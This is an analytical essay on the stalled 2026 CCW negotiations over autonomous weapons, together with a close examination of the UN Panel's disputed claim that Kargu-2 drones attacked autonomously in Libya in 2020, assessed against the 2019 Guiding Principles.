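Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters of negotiations, including a majority (70) of the 128 CCW parties. France, one of the two governments behind the 2019 declaration, said it could accept a negotiating mandate but would also work towards something less. Brazil and Ireland ruled out simply renewing the old mandate.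 Russia wanted the Group to "remain a forum for discussions". The United States did not rule out work on an instrument, but it asked for a mandate of several years, more annual sessions and possibly subgroups of specialists.

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, and Russia blocked the agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rest of the week. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account reflects this, but it describes the successive drafts in enough detail for a reader to judge what changed.

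Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states also supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which usually means delegations have not agreed on them, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the parties discussed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing international humanitarian law, though few people in the room seemed to know what a framework protocol was.

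During the night the states that wanted a treaty gave way step by step. Instead of a protocol, they first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then gave up the presumption. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three both phrases were gone.

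The talks ended just before five on Saturday, 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a *Guardian* report. The parties had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Drafting will continue until 2028, and the Group is to recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

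Løvold says this process gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules, but they already had one under the consensus rule. The new mandate is a small advance on earlier ones, since the parties asked for "possible measures" in 2021, elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. But it is a defeat compared with what a majority wanted on Monday, because the states that objected to a treaty can now object to a recommendation for one.

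Løvold mentions neither an endorsement of the elements nor a reaffirmation of the 2019 principles. The parties themselves endorsed the principles in November 2019. Without a similar decision, the elements would remain the work of the Group and carry less weight, even though they contain more.

### Whether to stay in the CCW

In principle (k) the parties agreed that the CCW "offers an appropriate framework". By September 2026 some of them were making stronger claims. Russia called the CCW "the best possible platform", and South Africa called it the "most appropriate and credible framework". South Korea described the Group in similar terms. Principle (k) does not support these claims, because it leaves room for other forums and does not rank them.

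The main alternative is the UN General Assembly, where states decide by vote and no single government can block a resolution. It has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in three successive years (78/241, 79/62 and 80/57). In the latest, the Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon, including autonomous ones, "that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", which Principle (a) implies but does not state. It also warned that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and spread to armed groups, but acknowledged that new technology might help protect civilians in some circumstances. The Assembly welcomed the Group's work, so voting for the resolution did not mean voting to leave the CCW. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can use one to start treaty negotiations.

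The argument for staying is mainly about who takes part. Singapore said that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to build and use LAWS stayed out of it. South Africa wants a treaty but opposes moving the talks, because it expects separate forums to deepen the divisions between states. India warned against a "parallel set of rules". Paragraph 25 supports their case, since Russia, China and the United States all accepted it. We would learn little about what those three are prepared to restrict from a description written without them.

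Those who favour leaving the CCW can point to the night of 20 November, when a majority gave up nearly everything it had asked for and still did not get negotiations. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now act elsewhere. Bot Mutiny repeats the *Guardian*'s remark that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in thirty years. That is slightly overstated, because the parties adopted Protocol V on explosive remnants in 2003, though it deals mostly with clearing up after a war. Even Belgium, which respected the wish to stay, warned in March that the forum "risks to become a debating club".

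The landmine ban is the obvious precedent for negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, and it supports both sides of the argument over whether to do so. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their restrictions on mines but did not ban them, so a group of governments negotiated a ban outside the CCW the following year. Most states joined the ban, but Russia, China and the United States never did. The Baltic states left it in December 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could give its members clear limits and their arms makers a definite standard to design to, but members would face the same pressure to leave if a neighbour outside the treaty fielded the weapons first.

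States can use more than one forum. The Group can draft until 2028 while other states begin negotiations elsewhere, though small delegations would struggle to staff both. Panama had this sort of burden in mind in September, when it proposed that the Group meet for no more than five days if the parties merely repeated the old mandate.

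## The alleged Kargu-2 attack in Libya and the principles

Four months after the CCW parties endorsed the principles, an offensive began near Tripoli. Several news outlets later reported that it may have been the first time an autonomous weapon hunted people. The claim is based on two sentences from a United Nations panel that was monitoring an arms embargo. Those sentences do not establish that any drone chose and attacked a target on its own, and hardly anyone has cited the Guiding Principles in discussing the case. But the case shows what an investigator would need to know to apply the principles, and how little of that information is public.

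### What the Panel wrote

In early 2020 the UN-recognised Government of National Accord held Tripoli with Turkish support. Forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya, had been attacking the city since April 2019. On 27 March 2020 the government's prime minister announced a counter-offensive, and within about ten weeks Haftar's troops had left the outskirts of the capital. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) called the advanced technology Turkey had brought in "a decisive element" in their defeat.

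The disputed sentences are in paragraph 63. The experts wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. They added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

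Because of the word "or", the first sentence would still be true if drones flown by remote pilots, such as the Bayraktar TB2 mentioned earlier in the same paragraph, had carried out all of these attacks. "Remotely engaged" describes a pilot at a screen at least as well as a machine acting alone, and a drone that does not require a data link may still have one.

The case that the drones were autonomous rests on the words "programmed" and "find". Many missiles are fire-and-forget, meaning that a person picks the target and the missile then needs no further guidance. A weapon that also finds the target does a job that a person would otherwise do. So the experts apparently meant that someone had set up these drones to attack by themselves. They did not say who, or how they knew.

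The Panel also did not attribute any death to the Kargu-2. The "significant casualties" in the next paragraph of its report are Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, not soldiers. The date of the attacks is also uncertain. Accounts usually give March 2020, when the offensive began, but the Panel wrote only that the attacks came "subsequently", and it dates its identification of the Kargu-2 in Libya to 27 May.

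The Panel's account of the fighting cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, social media and the Panel's own work. Annex 30, on the Kargu-2, is a one-page infographic that calls the drone a "loitering munition". The French site Theatrum Belli objected that the experts had worked mostly from a distance and could hardly assert full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic. The doubt is reasonable, though a confidential source who had handled the drones could have known how they were set up. If the Panel had such a source, it did not disclose what it learned from them.

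### What the Kargu-2 can do

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It weighs about seven kilograms, and one soldier can carry it. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), a product description from before the controversy, gives a range of 5 km and a flight time of 30 minutes. It also lists "both autonomous and manual modes" and advertises an "Autonomous and Precise Hit".

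A loitering munition can attack in three ways that would look much the same from the ground. An operator can fly it by watching its camera feed over a radio link, then pick a target and order the dive. The operator can also mark a target and let the software keep the camera locked on it. The drone may then need no link for the last stretch, though a person still chose the target. In a fully autonomous attack, someone sets the search area and the type of target beforehand, and the software classifies what the camera picks up and starts the attack when it finds a match.

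STM denies that the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment, according to The EurAsian Times. Güleryüz said the autonomy was for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart, and that for anything more "we are not there yet". İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied it, but he said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field" but that Turkish forces never engaged a target they had not fully identified.

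The two denials agree about what happened but not about what the drone could have done. Unnamed Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times. They said the drones flew themselves to the target area and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. The dispute is therefore over whether the drones attacked autonomously. Everyone who has denied that they did had an interest in doing so, but nobody has published evidence against them.

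STM's own descriptions of the Kargu still differ on the operator's role. According to STM's *KARGU* product page, the operator "fully" performs the strike. In a press release of 21 May 2026, STM (2026) said that twenty Kargus under a single operator had hit targets with live warheads at a Turkish military exercise, and Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". Both statements can be true only if performing a strike includes launching a swarm and leaving the rest to its software. The exercise is poor evidence about the alleged attack in Libya, since STM had six years between the two to improve the drone.

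### From two sentences to a headline

When the Panel's findings came out in March 2021, UN News' *Libya arms embargo 'totally ineffective'* (2021) led with the embargo. The drone became news only in late May, after Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unmanned weapons, wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* quoted his conditional claim that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of its kind.

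Other outlets weakened the condition or dropped it. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* kept the words "if confirmed" but opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had "attacked soldiers". Business Insider's headline described a "rogue killer drone" hunting down a human target "without being instructed to". Military Africa (2021) reported as fact that the drone had killed someone without instruction. The claim that the drone acted without instruction contradicts the Panel's account, because a drone programmed to attack is following instructions.

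Specialists replied within days. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints the best-known correction, which James Vincent published in The Verge on 3 June 2021. Vincent pointed out that the Panel had never stated outright that robots killed people without supervision. Kallenborn told him that the text "heavily implies" the use of machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. McDonald also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which made it hard to attribute casualties to one weapon. Vincent also made an error, misreading the "significant casualties" as Haftar's soldiers. Rešlová asks students whether the Panel was clear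 about the autonomous mode and whether it claimed any casualties from the drone; in paragraphs 63 and 64, it did neither.

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) that Defense One (2021) also ran that June, found it "impossible to say" whether the drones were autonomous. They would meet most definitions of LAWS if they could tell many kinds of target apart and complete an attack alone, but would be closer to heat-seeking missiles if they only locked on to targets and tracked them. UNIDIR guessed that they were somewhere in between, and it counted programming the drones as a form of human control. It was more confident that they would have made mistakes "constantly" in such a complex setting. That is plausible for image recognition in a war zone, but no public record of the drones'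 performance in Libya supports it.

In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, published on 10 June 2021 by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, the international law professor Hitoshi Nasu called the argument about a first robot killing "misguided". Nasu asked instead whether the drone could operate within the law and whether its users had employed it lawfully. Knowing that a drone was autonomous does not show whether an attack was lawful, since an autonomous drone can hit a lawful target and a remotely piloted one can kill a civilian.

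### The breach the Panel found

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found that Turkey had violated the arms embargo by transferring the Kargu-2. The panel's table of violations also lists frigates, howitzers and a diving course for government forces. The embargo, imposed by paragraph 9 of Security Council resolution 1970 (2011), applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous, so a Kargu-2 with no autonomous functions would also have breached it. World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban 'Killer Robots' Just Got a Boost* made this point when the alleged attack made headlines.

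The table also lists an Israeli-made Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, which received no headlines. The Harpy is a loitering munition from the 1980s that can circle for up to nine hours and dive on any enemy radar it detects, without an operator choosing which one. If attacking without human supervision were enough to make a weapon a "killer robot", the term would fit the Harpy better than the Kargu-2. The Kargu-2 seemed new because its software might be able to pick out people from a camera image.

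Unlike the Guiding Principles, the embargo is binding and has a standing panel to monitor it, but it still did not keep the drones out. In June 2020 three Turkish frigates prevented an EU naval operation from inspecting a ship bound for Misrata, and the Panel described the embargo as "totally ineffective". The Panel's latest annual report again named Turkey among the states in breach, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). Even a binding rule can fail when powerful states ignore it, but the embargo did at least make the Panel responsible for finding out what Turkey had sent and naming it in public.

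### Who has cited the principles

Hardly anyone has applied the Guiding Principles to the alleged attack. No government seems to have accused Turkey or the Tripoli authorities of breaking them, and the UN Panel of Experts on Libya did not use them in its account of the fighting. The principles are not binding, and a critic who wants to accuse a state of breaking a rule will naturally choose one that is, in this case the UN arms embargo on Libya.

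An undated commentary on the website CESCUBE comes closest to citing the principles as a failure. It discusses the CCW's "guiding principles" alongside the use of autonomous weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and argues that practice is outpacing the rules. It does not identify a principle that anyone broke in Libya. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, also undated, makes a similar complaint about the CCW talks and says the technology is in use "without regulation". That is an overstatement, because IHL regulates the use of every weapon in an armed conflict.

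Nasu came closest to using the case as evidence that existing law is enough. On 10 June 2021 he argued that the law already forbids autonomous weapons that cannot comply with it, and that commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use. Principles (a), (b) and (d) contain the same ideas, but Nasu drew them from existing law and did not mention the 2019 text. UNIDIR did not mention it either when it called that month for new norms on weapons that fall between automatic and autonomous.

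### Applying principles (a) to (f)

No court or committee can enforce the principles themselves, so the practical question is whether anyone could enforce the law behind each one.

Under principle (a), IHL applies fully, so the lawfulness of the attacks depends partly on who or what was targeted. Retreating soldiers and military supply convoys are generally lawful targets. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are not, and Nasu doubted that image recognition could reliably spot someone who was unconscious or had internal injuries. Nasu wrote that using a drone knowing that it could not spare such people might amount to an order to give no quarter, which is forbidden. To judge the attacks, an investigator would need to know who was hit, whether anyone had tried to surrender, and whether civilians were nearby, none of which is public. Libyan or Turkish courts could investigate,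 and so in principle could the International Criminal Court, because resolution 1970 also referred Libya to its prosecutor. But a prosecutor would need evidence of a particular crime, and the Panel's two sentences do not identify any specific strike.

Under principle (b), humans remain responsible for the decision to use the weapon, whichever mode it was in. The Panel wrote that the weapons "were programmed" but did not say who programmed them. It could have been an STM engineer, a Turkish adviser or a Libyan operator, and each would have made a different decision. If Güleryüz is right that someone pressed a button for every strike, the person to question is whoever pressed it, but that person has not been named. A state can be legally responsible for what its forces did, but no outside body can make Turkey or Libya say who chose the settings.

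The drone's mode matters most for (c), on human-machine interaction. An investigator would want to know whether an operator picked each target, how large an area the drone searched and whether anyone could call it off. The drone can fly for only half an hour, which limits how long it can search. In an August 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, away from civilians and under close supervision. Sending an autonomous Kargu-2 after fleeing soldiers would have clearly departed from that practice. It would not automatically have breached (c), under which the interaction need only ensure lawful use. Even with all the facts, an investigator would still have to answer the questions under (a). The Group of Governmental Experts could discuss the matter, but Turkey could block any finding.

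Principle (d) calls for accountability, for example through a responsible chain of human command. Demir said that the Turkish armed forces had a procedure for the final order that was "far from any ambiguity". But the Panel described an offensive by forces affiliated with the Tripoli government. These forces included several thousand Syrian fighters, and Turkish officers advised them. A clear Turkish procedure would show who was accountable only if Turkish officers gave the orders. Al-Monitor's sources mentioned operators on the ground but didn't say whose they were. Turkish commanders and those of the Tripoli forces could investigate their own people, and the ICC could pursue individuals for war crimes, but nobody can require the two governments to explain how they divided command.

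Under principle (e), legal review would fall to Turkey as the developer and to the Tripoli government as the recipient. According to STM, the Turkish armed forces adopted the Kargu in 2018, so any Turkish review at that stage came before the 2019 text. It is not publicly known whether Turkey carried out a review, or whether it covered autonomous attacks on people. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it had no treaty duty to carry out a review, and no international body would have checked the result.

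More is known about (f), under which states should consider the risks of hacking, theft and proliferation when they develop or acquire such weapons. Turkey sent the drones into a civil war under an arms embargo, where militias had infiltrated state institutions and terrorist groups were still active. The product description lists an emergency self-destruct, which might keep a lost drone out of the wrong hands, but does not mention protection against hacking. Turkey may have weighed these risks and decided to go ahead, which (f) would allow. The Security Council could have acted on the transfer itself under the embargo, but not under (f). By May 2026 STM had exported the Kargu to 15 countries. Under (f), buyers should consider the same risks but do not have to report their conclusions to anyone.
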